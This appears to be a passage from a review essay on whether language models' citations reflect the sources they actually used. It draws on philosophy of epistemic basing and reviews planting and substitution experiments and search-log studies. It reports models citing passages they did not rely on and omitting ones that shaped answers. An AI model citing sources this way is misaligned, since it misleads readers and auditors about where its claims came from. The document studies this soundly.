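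Philosophers call this overdetermination. An example is a table with a leg at each corner and a fifth in the centre, where either the four or the one could hold it up. If a person has two reasons like this for a belief, the belief rests on both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The deletion test would suggest that it rests on neither. So would a simple version of what Bondy (2017) calls the dispositional account in *Epistemic basing relation*. On this version, a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise the belief or give it up on losing that reason.

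Suppose that the centre leg is slightly too short to reach the floor. It holds nothing up, but it would bear the weight if someone removed the other four. Marshall Swain called a reason like this a pseudo-overdeterminant and counted it as a basis for belief, partly to agree with Lehrer about the lawyer. A passage could be like the short leg if the model answers from memory but would have used the passage if the answer had not been in its memory.

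Joseph Tolliver objected to Swain with the example of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from it. If she had somehow lost the measurement but kept both beliefs, she could have inferred the length from the period. Swain's theory therefore seems to imply that her belief about the length rests on her belief about the period, which is backwards. This is a good objection, and it applies to citations too. A model may not have used a passage even if it would have done so in other circumstances. Unfortunately, deleting or altering the passage can't distinguish between a passage the model used and one it would have used only in other circumstances.

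Two passages that give the same fact cause a similar problem. If the model can't give the answer without a source, the answer disappears only when both passages are deleted. Tests that delete one part of the input at a time assume that the parts contribute independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, and here they don't. Altering one passage isn't much better, because the two then conflict, and the result depends on which one influences the answer more.

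Kevin McCain's account of basing partly solves the problem, since it defines a cause by what would happen if other, redundant causes were set aside. A researcher can delete passage 2 before testing passage 1, but setting aside a model's memory is harder. The researcher can choose questions that the model can't answer without documents, but the results may not apply to questions like the Berlin one. When two passages are redundant, citing either is reasonable, as long as nobody takes the citation to mean that the answer would have been different without that passage.

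Sometimes a passage only makes the model more confident in an answer, such as "Berlin", that it would have given anyway. The two measures of contribution from Worledge and colleagues give different results here. The passage contributes if we measure how well the model predicts the answer, but not if we check whether the answer changes. The definition of citation faithfulness doesn't specify how much influence is enough, and if any amount counts, nearly every passage in the context might qualify. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness is a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree. That seems right for citations, since a passage that slightly raises an already high probability confirms the answer more than it produces it.

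A passage can also affect an answer without supporting it. Alvin Plantinga describes suddenly seeing Sylvia, becoming rattled, and dropping a cup of tea on his leg. His belief that he sees Sylvia helps to cause his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not evidence that his leg hurts. Similarly, suppose a small model is asked for the capital of Germany and gives "Bonn" a slightly higher probability than "Berlin". A passage about Berlin's nightlife then raises the probability of "Berlin" enough that the model answers correctly. The passage changed the answer, but the fact that Berlin is the capital came from the model's memory.

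The support condition excludes the night-life passage. It doesn't exclude a version that also contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", even if the model reacts only to the name. All three conditions then seem to hold, unless we require, as Wallat and colleagues do, that the information itself come from the document. A citation to such a passage directs the reader to good evidence but gives the wrong idea of where the model got the fact.

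McCain excludes the Sylvia case by counting only direct causes. The drawback is that if Sally infers one belief from her premises and a second belief from the first, the second doesn't rest on the premises, although it depends on them. Under McCain's rule, when an early page leads a research agent to the page it cites, the answer depends on the early page but rests only on the cited one. The rule is sensible for a citation mark, which has to be short, but it leaves out too much for an investigation into why the agent searched where it did.

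A model can use a passage and misread it. Suppose the passage reads "Bonn was the capital of West Germany until 1990", and the model answers that the capital of Germany is Bonn. Deleting the passage would probably change the answer, and so would replacing "Bonn" with another city. By any causal standard, the answer rests on the passage. Bondy and Carter allow that a person can base a belief on a good reason while misunderstanding how the reason supports it, in which case the belief has a basis but isn't justified.

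Under Wallat and colleagues' definition, the citation to the Bonn passage is unfaithful because the passage doesn't support the answer. But they also describe faithfulness as accurately representing how the model derived its answer, which this citation does. An auditor would want this citation most, because it leads her straight to the misreading. If she sees only the word "unfaithful", she can't tell whether the model misread a source or never used it, and the two faults need different repairs. It would be better to report support and influence separately.

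### When the two tests disagree

The table shows the most likely reading of each pair of results for a citation whose source supports the answer.

| Does the answer change without the passage? | Does it follow an altered passage? | Likely explanation | What this implies for the citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model got the fact from the passage. | It names a source the answer depended on. |
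| No | Yes | Memory or another passage would also have been enough. | It names a source that can change the answer, though perhaps not the one that produced it. |
| Yes | No | The passage prompted a memory, or the altered fact was too implausible for the model to accept. | It may give the wrong origin for the fact. |
| No | No | The model answered from memory, or another passage contained the same fact. | It may be post-rationalised. |

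A developer's instructions can also produce the result in the third row. If the developer tells a model to answer only when the documents cover the question, deleting the passage may turn "Berlin" into a refusal, even if the model would have produced the word from memory. In that case, the passage met the condition for answering but did not supply the answer.

The last row does not prove post-rationalisation. If passages 1 and 2 both name Berlin and the model relies on both, it may keep its answer when the researcher deletes or alters only passage 1. To test for this, the researcher would have to change both passages. Even then, a model that still answers "Berlin" may have switched to its memory, which the first requirement of Wallat and colleagues allows.

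The choice of test depends on how the result will be used. The lawyer whose memo cites an overturned judgment needs the deletion test, while the auditor considering whether to correct a faulty guideline needs the substitution test. For an answer in the second row, the lawyer would learn that the conclusion survives without the judgment, and the auditor would learn that correcting the guideline is likely to work. If the auditor ran only the deletion test, she might conclude that the guideline had no effect and leave the error in place.

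## Evidence that models cite sources they did not use

Most of the evidence on whether models use the sources they cite comes from two tests. In a planting test, researchers copy words from a model's answer into another passage and see whether the model then cites that passage. In a substitution test, they alter a fact in the passages. Published rates range from about 1% to 57%, and much of the variation comes from differences between the tests.

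### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the planting test on Command R+ in 2024, with 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. One question asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*:

1. Command R+ answered from its retrieved passages. It wrote "Carl Weathers" and cited passages 1 and 2 for the name.
2. The researchers copied the name to the end of an unrelated passage, about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
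3. They added this passage to the context and asked the question again.
4. They checked which passages the model now cited for the name. It cited passages 1 and 2 and the one about Nixon.

The Nixon passage contains the actor's name but doesn't connect it with any film. Wallat and colleagues treat a citation like this as a sign of post-rationalisation, because the model seems to have selected a passage that matches the words of its answer rather than one that provides evidence for it.

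A repeat of the test used two other kinds of passage: those the model had judged relevant but never cited, and those it had cited for a different statement in the same answer.

| Where the researchers planted the words | Cases | Cases where the same words reappeared in the answer | Cases where the model cited the planted passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
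| A relevant passage the model had not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The rates leave out the 30% to 37% of cases in which the model worded its new answer differently, because the researchers had no matching statement whose citations they could compare. If those cases counted as ones where the model ignored the planted words, the rates would be 9%, 39% and 35%.

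Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The figure comes from a test in which researchers planted the answer's words in a relevant passage. When Command R+ repeated those words, it cited the planted passage 57% of the time. The figure doesn't measure how often the citations the model normally writes are unfaithful.

The difference between 12% and 57% also suggests that the model does more than match words. If it only matched words, it would cite the passage about Nixon as often as a passage about boxing films. But a relevant passage may already contain a good deal of information about Apollo Creed, and adding "Carl Weathers" may nearly complete the evidence, in which case citing the passage isn't clearly a mistake.

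Command R+ can also cite the planted passage while keeping all its original citations. It cited three passages per statement on average, so one more is a small change. In the *Rocky* example, a reader who opened passage 1 or 2 would still have found good evidence.

Wallat and colleagues first reported these three rates in a December 2024 preprint. The version published in July 2025 keeps them and adds a check on whether the planted passages lacked the statements they were cited for. Whenever the model had cited a planted passage, the researchers asked the question again with only that passage in the context. The model reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the kind of passage. With passages that the model had originally cited, it did so in 30% to 43% of cases. They conclude that most of the planted passages did not contain the statement.

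That conclusion is reasonable, but the check gave less clear results than Wallat and colleagues expected. They had predicted a rate near zero for the planted passages and a higher one for the cited passages. One difficulty is that the model could have produced "Carl Weathers" from memory whichever passage it had. The check didn't include a run with the same question and passage but without the planted words, which would have shown how often this happens.

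### Subtracting what happens without the planted words

A planting test has to show that the planted words caused the citation. Khan and Bhuyan added a control for this when they repeated the test in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They calculated

effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted).

Their prompt also required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence, so the model, unlike Command R+, could cite the planted passage for a sentence only by dropping that sentence's original citation.

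When asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the context and still supported the claim.

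A simple rule selected the four consecutive words in the claim that had the most characters in total. To score the result, software found the sentence in the new answer that shared the most words with the original claim and checked whether that sentence cited the planted passage.

The value of the control depends on the kind of passage. It is always zero for a relevant passage that the model had not originally cited for the claim. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the researchers had set the model to give the same output for the same input, so the model again does not cite the passage.

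Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control when they swapped in a passage from another question and planted words in it, because they had made two changes at once. Without the planted words, the models cited the passage from the other question in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control without planted words matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because the answer cited them, so if a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the rate without planting is 100%. With planting, it is 79% to 90%, depending on the dataset. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in 69 of 69 cases without the planted words and in 58 of 69 with them. The high rate with planting therefore results from how the researchers selected the passages and is not evidence of post-rationalisation. When they counted only citations attached to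 the matching sentence, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

The original 12% for Command R+ on unrelated passages is probably close to right, if Command R+ cites irrelevant passages as rarely as the Qwen models do. The 57% needs no correction as long as the model's output doesn't vary between identical runs. The 55% probably holds, although neither study ran the control on Command R+. It would be largely an artefact if it included citations anywhere in the answer, but Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted statement.

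Khan and Bhuyan obtained these rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after subtracting the control:

| Dataset | Words planted in a relevant, uncited passage | Words planted in a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia, questions with several answers) | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 2.1% |

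The reported rate on Wikipedia-based questions is roughly one citation in seven. This fits Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI was one in eleven. The low rate on RAGTruth could be due to its web text or its longer answers, but four datasets are too few to tell. A rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general.

These rates are far below 57%, but the studies differ in too many ways to say why. The limit of one citation per sentence probably lowered the rate for Qwen. Counting every case, including those in which the planted words didn't reappear, may also have lowered it. Khan and Bhuyan defend counting every case by pointing out that the same four words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted anything.

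Some of the moved citations are also less harmful than the one to the cartoon. For 37% of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from the same document, so a reader who follows a moved citation may still find the evidence nearby.

Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise a more serious difficulty. After planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim, and the model is prompted to answer only from the passages, so a model that cites the altered passage may be following this instruction. They did not examine the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explains the citation. The explanation seems fairly plausible when the passage is relevant, and less so when it is unrelated. The rates for unrelated passages were lower but still well above zero on all four datasets.

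### Search agents trained to give correct answers

A model that learns to find answers by searching might also learn to cite what it found. Developers train many search agents by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and they usually reward correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All three started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so any difference from that model must come from the additional training.

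The agents did no better than their base model. On Natural Questions, the base model cited the planted passage in 14.0% of cases, and the agents did so in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%. The only statistically significant difference on any dataset was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the base model (5.9% against 2.9%).

We would expect this from the rewards, because an agent that finds the right answer receives the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one. R-Search also receives rewards for steps in its search, but these don't depend on the citations either.

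Khan and Bhuyan conclude that rewarding correct answers "buys nothing in citation faithfulness", which is stronger than their data allow. Their samples were large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. Since the base rate on Natural Questions was 14.0%, training could have cut it by nearly half without the experiment reliably detecting the change. For Search-R1, the 95% confidence interval on that dataset runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse. The experiment does rule out that this training nearly eliminates the problem.

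The researchers also turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This made the comparison fair, but it took the agents out of the setting they had trained for. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, possibly because it would normally have searched again. An agent might also cite differently when it chooses its own sources, which this experiment did not test.

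### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues published the largest substitution test of cited answers in November 2026. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions that call for longer answers. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages, with citations.
2. Software finds a value, typically a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, and replaces it throughout the passages with a false one.
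3. The model answers again from the edited passages.
4. If the new answer gives the false value, the researchers label the claim as coming from the context. If it gives the original value, they label it as coming from memory.

They excluded values that also appeared in the question, because the model could have copied them from there. They also discarded answers that gave neither value, about a fifth of the cases.

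When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967. The date is false, but the model took it from the passages, as its citations implied. When the passages gave 1952 as the year of *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model kept the correct year, 1977, but still cited three of the passages.

| Model | Claims labelled as coming from memory | Share of those claims with a citation | Share of context-based claims with a citation |
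|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited memory-based claims about as often as context-based ones, so the presence of a citation hardly helps a reader distinguish the two. The two smallest models often failed to follow the citation format. The citations in the table come from the second run, in which the passages contradicted the memory-based claims. A careful reader could have caught the citation for 1977 because the cited passages gave 1952, but the same sentence and citations would have looked sound with the original passages.

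Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size. The rise is clear between the two smallest models and the largest, but less clear among the 3B, 7B and 14B models, whose confidence intervals overlap. One likely reason for the rise is that larger models remember more. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in 13.2% of the 220 cases where it could produce that value without any passages, and in 2.9% of the 205 cases where it couldn't. But size isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B had almost twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size. Abbas and colleagues suspect that larger models would have higher rates, but they tested nothing above 14 billion parameters.

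The rate also depends on how far the false value is from the true one. By default, the software moved a year by 18 to 40 years, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 8.2%. The rate fell to 4.6% when the software moved the year by only 2 to 5, and rose to 16.3% when it moved the year by 120 to 200. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates for the small, default and large changes were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%. It is sensible for a model to reject a nineteenth-century date for the iPhone, and Abbas and colleagues accept that their test is better described as measuring "resistance to contradicting evidence". They think the smallest change comes closest to measuring what they intended.

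The rate for Qwen2.5-7B also rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when the prompt contained four worked examples of cited answers instead of none. Varying the number of passages from one to ten had no clear effect.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the passage's false value along with the value it had memorized and an objection to the source. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, for example, it gave the false year, 2029, and added that the dates in the passages seemed too high and might be an error. The test had not allowed for such answers, and Abbas and colleagues count their claims as context-based because they assert the passage's value. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. For a reader, these may be the best answers in the experiment because they reveal that the passage conflicts with the model's memorized information.

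Three annotators who did not know the automatic labels judged 120 of this model's answers. Their majority verdict matched the label in 83% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the software had labelled the claim as context-based but the annotators thought it came from memory, mostly because the model had objected to the passage. If the annotators are right, the published rate for this model is too low.

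### An error in the passage titles

An earlier round of checking revealed a mistake in the test. The software replaced values in the body of each passage but not in its title. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" had a body edited to give the year as 2029, the model could still get 2016 from the title. The test would then wrongly label the answer as coming from memory.

Depending on the experiment, 31% to 95% of the claims originally labelled as memory-based still had the true value visible in a title or in the question. After Abbas and colleagues corrected the software and repeated the tests, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. They estimate that the mistake had roughly doubled the rates overall, though the fall on QAMPARI was much steeper, from 16.2% to 2.4%.

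The uncorrected rates were all between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues at first took this consistency across datasets as a sign that the finding was stable. Other substitution tests could contain the same mistake, since it is easy to overlook a title, caption or web address that still contains the original fact. Readers of such studies should check which parts of the passages the researchers edited.

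The corrected test still covers only claims that contain a number. About 70% of the ASQA answers had a suitable value, but only 21.8% of the QAMPARI answers and 16.5% of the answers to ELI5, whose questions ask for explanations, had one. The QAMPARI figure of 2.4% comes from three claims out of 124. We don't know whether models rely on memory more or less when they explain a cause or summarise an argument.

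### Why 57% and 8% are not rival estimates

The 57% and 8% figures for unfaithful citations measure different things, so both could be right, even for a single model.

| | Planting test | Substitution test |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers change | They add words from the answer to one other passage. | They replace a fact in every passage that contains it. |
| What they count | Claims for which the model cites the altered passage | Claims for which the model keeps its original value |
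| Result in question | 57% (273 of 476 statements, Command R+, 2024) | 8.2% (35 of 426 claims, Qwen2.5-7B, November 2026) |
| What a high rate suggests | The model places citations partly by matching words. | The model often prefers its memory to a passage that contradicts it. |

A model that takes every answer from the passages but then places its citations by searching for matching words would do very badly on the planting test and perfectly on the substitution test. A model that answers everything from memory and then carefully selects a supporting passage would get the opposite results. A low rate on one test therefore doesn't imply a low rate on the other.

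The test shows that four stray words can redirect a citation, but it doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Heath Ledger's name in the Heath Ledger article in both runs, then attached the citation to the cartoon in the second. The result also casts some doubt on the original citation, even though it was correct, because the model may have chosen the article only for containing the right words. Khan and Bhuyan go further and say that the model cited a source it did not use. This is likely, since the model had given the same answer before the words were there, but the test doesn't establish where the name came from in either run.

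Similarly, a model that resists a false edit may still have relied on the passage when it was true, as in the earlier example of Berlin and Bonn. The model's original answers were the same whether the researchers later moved the year by 3 years or by 150, so the share that came from memory must also have been the same. Yet the measured rate rose from 4.6% to 16.3% with the larger edit. Most of that increase must reflect how the model reacted to the edit.

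The test can also miss answers that came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 values without any passages, but it abandoned 191 of them when the passages contradicted them. Some of its original answers may still have come from memory, as with the edited passages in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Based on these results alone, anywhere from almost none to about half of the model's original claims could have come from memory.

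Abbas and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than those for Command R+. The first two, that the tests are different and that the highest planting rates come from a condition designed to provoke the behaviour, seem right. They consider the third, the error in the passage titles, the most important. That error explains why their own rates were once higher, but it can't explain the rates for Command R+, because a planting test doesn't remove anything from the passages.

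The closest comparison is on QAMPARI, where both tests used Qwen2.5-7B. The planting test gave 9.1% and the substitution test 2.4%, but the prompts and retrieval methods differed. None of these studies ran both tests on the same answers. Doing so would show whether the citations that move are mainly those attached to claims the model made from memory, as post-rationalisation implies.

### What we know about commercial models

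As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a planting or substitution test of the citations written by a commercial model released in 2026. Several studies come close, but each lacks something important.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, from May 2026, reports the closest experiment to a substitution test. When given a sentence that contradicted what the model had learned in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. The rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5 when the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. These results suggest that commercial models rarely answer from memory when a supplied document contradicts it. But the experiment used one blunt sentence instead of retrieved passages and did not ask for citations.

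The prompt's instructions can greatly change such results. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.1 passages containing false answers to questions about events before its training cutoff. The model adopted the false answer in 42.7% of cases when the prompt allowed it to use both its own knowledge and the passage. The rate rose to 74.8% when the prompt told it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain. For events after the cutoff, where the model knew few of the answers, the rates were almost the same under both prompts (92.0% and 91.2%). A substitution rate for a commercial product would therefore depend on the developer's instructions as much as on the model.

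Research agents may also guess an answer before they search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this in several recent agents, mostly Chinese open models. More than half of their search queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the agents used it less than a third of the time. A citation to a page that only confirmed such a guess could be post-rationalised.

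But what the agents read did affect their answers. Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions in at least one of four attempts. When it could search a collection from which the researchers had removed all the supporting documents, it solved only 8.0%. The unhelpful documents evidently kept it from giving answers it could have given from memory. The study did not examine citations, so we can't tell whether the agents would have cited those documents.

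Finder, Elovic and colleagues (2026) report in *AX is the New AEO* that only 7% to 10% of the content of answers from agents running Claude and GPT-5.4 models came from training knowledge. The study covers nearly 38,000 runs of commercial models, but the figure doesn't come from a causal test. A judge model labelled each section of an answer, and it could choose training knowledge only if nothing the agent had retrieved could have supplied the content. Under that rule, a model that already had "Berlin" from training and then retrieved a page about Berlin would count as having used the page. The researchers also work for a company that rates how easily agents can read websites, so it has an interest in showing that agents rely on what they read.

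A model can use the passages it cites and still get a low score for "citation faithfulness". *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.417 and interprets this as low reliance on the cited passages. The score comes from RAGAs, a set of automatic measures that compare an answer with the text supplied to the model. It measures how well the passages support the answer, so a low score could equally mean that the model used the passages but added claims they don't support, or cited the wrong one.

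Neither test requires access to a model's internal workings. A researcher can supply documents to a commercial model, ask for citations, edit the documents and ask again. The 8,970 questions put to five models in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cost about $95, so expense is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Products that search the live web are harder to test, because an outside researcher usually can't edit the pages they retrieve.

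## Evidence that models use sources they do not cite

The planting and substitution tests check whether a model used the sources it cites. The opposite error is omission, where a source changed the answer but isn't cited. Wallat and colleagues' definition of citation faithfulness applies to one citation at a time, so every citation in an answer could be faithful even if the source that most influenced the answer is missing.

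Search logs show which pages a system found or opened but didn't cite, but not whether those pages affected the answer. Experiments that change the context can show that an uncited passage affected the output. Instructions and earlier messages can also change an answer, but they can't be cited as sources because they aren't sources.

### Pages found but not cited

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, counted uncited pages for 13,929 answers from search assistants. The answers date from March and April 2025 and come from LMArena, where users compare two models' answers to the same question. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the number of different pages cited from the number in the search log, and they called the difference the attribution gap. They ignored citations that led nowhere or pointed to pages missing from the log.

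| | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Sonar (Perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |

GPT-4o seems to do best, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that its logs listed only the pages it cited. About 7% of its citations pointed to pages that weren't in the logs, which suggests that the logs were incomplete. The 92% for Gemini may also be misleading, because Google returns Gemini's citations in a table separate from the answer and a count of links in the text could have missed some.

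A larger problem is that a log doesn't show whether the model used a page. Strauss and colleagues count every logged page as read because they assume the provider had already removed the irrelevant ones. A gap of five between logged and cited pages could therefore mean that the model used five pages without citing them, or that it used none of them. Strauss and colleagues were mainly concerned that publishers get neither credit nor payment when assistants use their pages. The gap is a reasonable starting point for that argument, but it is weak evidence of why a model gave a particular answer.

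Logs have since improved, and OpenAI's documentation now describes a field that lists all the pages the model consulted. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sent to the browser between March and July 2026. With GPT-5.5 Instant, searches returned about 23 main pages per answer, and each answer cited 6.5 pages on average. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, the figures were 74 and 7.8. The counts of cited pages include supporting pages that users may not see listed separately. The gap is much wider than GPT-4o's, probably because the newer data show more of the search.

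An answer may lack citations because the model didn't search, not because it left out sources it used. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found that GPT-5.4-mini chose to search in 50.3% of 380 requests. When it didn't search, it still wrote a long answer but had no pages to cite.

Models also don't always open the pages that a search returns. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, on facts that had changed after its training. In 53.6% of its searches, it opened no page and answered from snippets, the short extracts in a list of search results. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, it received 18 results, opened none, and wrongly said yes, citing an outdated article on the company's site. The log doesn't record whether the other 17 snippets affected the answer.

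Walters and colleagues then gave seven model configurations the same search results and checked 2,988 answers for outdated facts. In 990 of these answers, about a third, the model had opened one or more pages but cited none of them. Of those 990 answers, 1.7% were outdated, compared with 6.4% of answers where the model opened no pages. This suggests that the uncited pages helped. But the weakest model also opened pages least often, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models.

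An uncited page can also affect an answer by leading the agent to the page it does cite. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) describes a test for this in which researchers delete one of ten search results at one step and replay the agent's search from there. Any change in what the agent does next comes from the missing document.

Models also often seem to list sources that contributed little to the answer. For *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 160,860 citations from Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen in June and July 2026. They used a language model to score how closely each source matched the answer, then sorted the citations by score into nominal, general and deep. Nominal citations, where the answer reflects little of the source's content, made up 55.1%. On DeepSeek and Yuanbao, the only platforms where the researchers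 could locate citation marks in the text, 39.3% of the listed sources were not cited in the body of the answer.

Zhen and colleagues also found that 13% of the 60,311 brand mentions in the answers matched nothing in the pages that the answer cited. The names may have come from an uncited page, from parametric memory, or from a part of a cited page that the software failed to capture. Comparing texts can't distinguish between these explanations or show that a nominal source had no influence. The researchers' institute shares its name with Aidso, the commercial monitoring tool that collected the answers, so they may have an interest in how companies measure their visibility in AI search.

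### Uncited passages that shift the answer

To show that an uncited passage had an effect, researchers have to change the context and run the model again. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and questions from HotpotQA that require facts from more than one document. The model answered from ten passages. The researchers then removed one passage at a time (leave-one-out) and scored each removal:

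influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the set of cited passages

Each change is scored from 0 (no difference) to 1 (nothing in common). A passage counts as influential if its score is at least the median for that question or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. Each passage then gets one of four labels, based on whether it was influential and whether the model cited it. The table shows how many passages received each label for one question, "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?"

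| | Influential | Not influential |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used: 1 | Hallucinated citation: 1 |
| Not cited | Uncited influential: 7 | Low influence: 1 |

The model correctly answered that both men were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence, so an ordinary citation check would find nothing wrong. But removing any one of seven uncited passages shifted the output, while the effect of removing one of the cited passages fell below the threshold. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers made the model more confident that the men were American.

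The example is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. The researchers did not remove passages when they ran all 7,405 questions, because testing every passage would have required about 11 runs per question, so we don't know whether the example is typical. They had also limited the model to two citations, so eight of the ten passages had to go uncited however much they influenced the answer.

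The threshold is also a problem because it depends on the median, so it labels about half the passages influential however small their effects. In this example it labelled eight, which can only happen if several scores are tied. The average score was 0.97 out of 1, so even the passage labelled "low influence" must have scored at least about 0.65. The labels rank the passages against each other but don't show that some mattered and others didn't.

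The score also counts rewording. If the model first answers "Yes" and then, with one passage removed, answers "Both men were American", the two answers share no words, so the change in wording gets the maximum score. Faizan and Alharthi prove that when the model is nearly certain of each word, a changed word implies a real shift in its probabilities. That makes random variation an unlikely explanation, but the shift can still be between two ways of saying the same thing. A count of how often removing a passage turned "yes" into "no" would be more informative.

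A model's citations may also depend on the order of the documents it is given. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, with five documents supplied for each question. In 81.8% of cases, the answers cited only the first two documents. The experiment didn't measure influence, so the other three may have had none, but the useful documents are unlikely to have come first so often.

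### When the model and the search ranking disagree

A reader without a complete citation list might assume that the highest-ranked search result influenced the answer most. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, tested this assumption with two search models and three open answering models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They gave the answering model different subsets of ten passages and measured how each passage changed the probability of the words in the original answer. They then compared each passage's influence with its search rank.

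Researchers report two kinds of disagreement between how highly a passage ranks in search and how much it influences the answer. In "wasted retrieval", the top search result is not among the three most influential passages. This happened in 16% to 77.5% of cases, depending on the models and the dataset. In "noise distraction", the most influential passage is not among the top three search results. This happened in 15% to 83% of cases.

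With ten passages, a random order would produce either result 70% of the time. On PopQA, a dataset of single-fact questions, the rate of wasted retrieval was between 72% and 77.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, so search rank was no better than chance at predicting whether the top result mattered. On QAMPARI, where the model has to collect several answers, the rate was 16% to 41%, so the ranking was much more informative.

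The search ranking may often be wrong, although the names of these failures imply that it is right. The search models relied heavily on nouns and names, and a passage can repeat the names in a question without containing the answer, in which case the model is right to ignore it. Still, Randl and colleagues found that correct answers were more likely when the two rankings agreed.

Randl and colleagues also found that influence was nearly all or nothing, with a few passages scoring high and the rest close to zero. This doesn't fit well with the Derrickson example, where almost every passage seemed to matter. The models and questions were different, and so was the way influence was measured. Randl and colleagues held the answer's original wording fixed, so one changed word couldn't alter the rest of it. Their result seems more reliable for that reason, at least for short contexts like theirs,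 where passages averaged 50 to 90 words. They didn't examine citations, so we don't know how often the few influential passages were the cited ones.

### Influences that no citation could name

Walters and colleagues required most answers to end with a fixed line, such as a verdict of "accurate", and allowed the model to write that it couldn't verify the claim. They added the line to make grading easier. In a separate check, requiring this line reduced the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points. A user who saw only the text and its sources couldn't know that the instruction had affected the answers.

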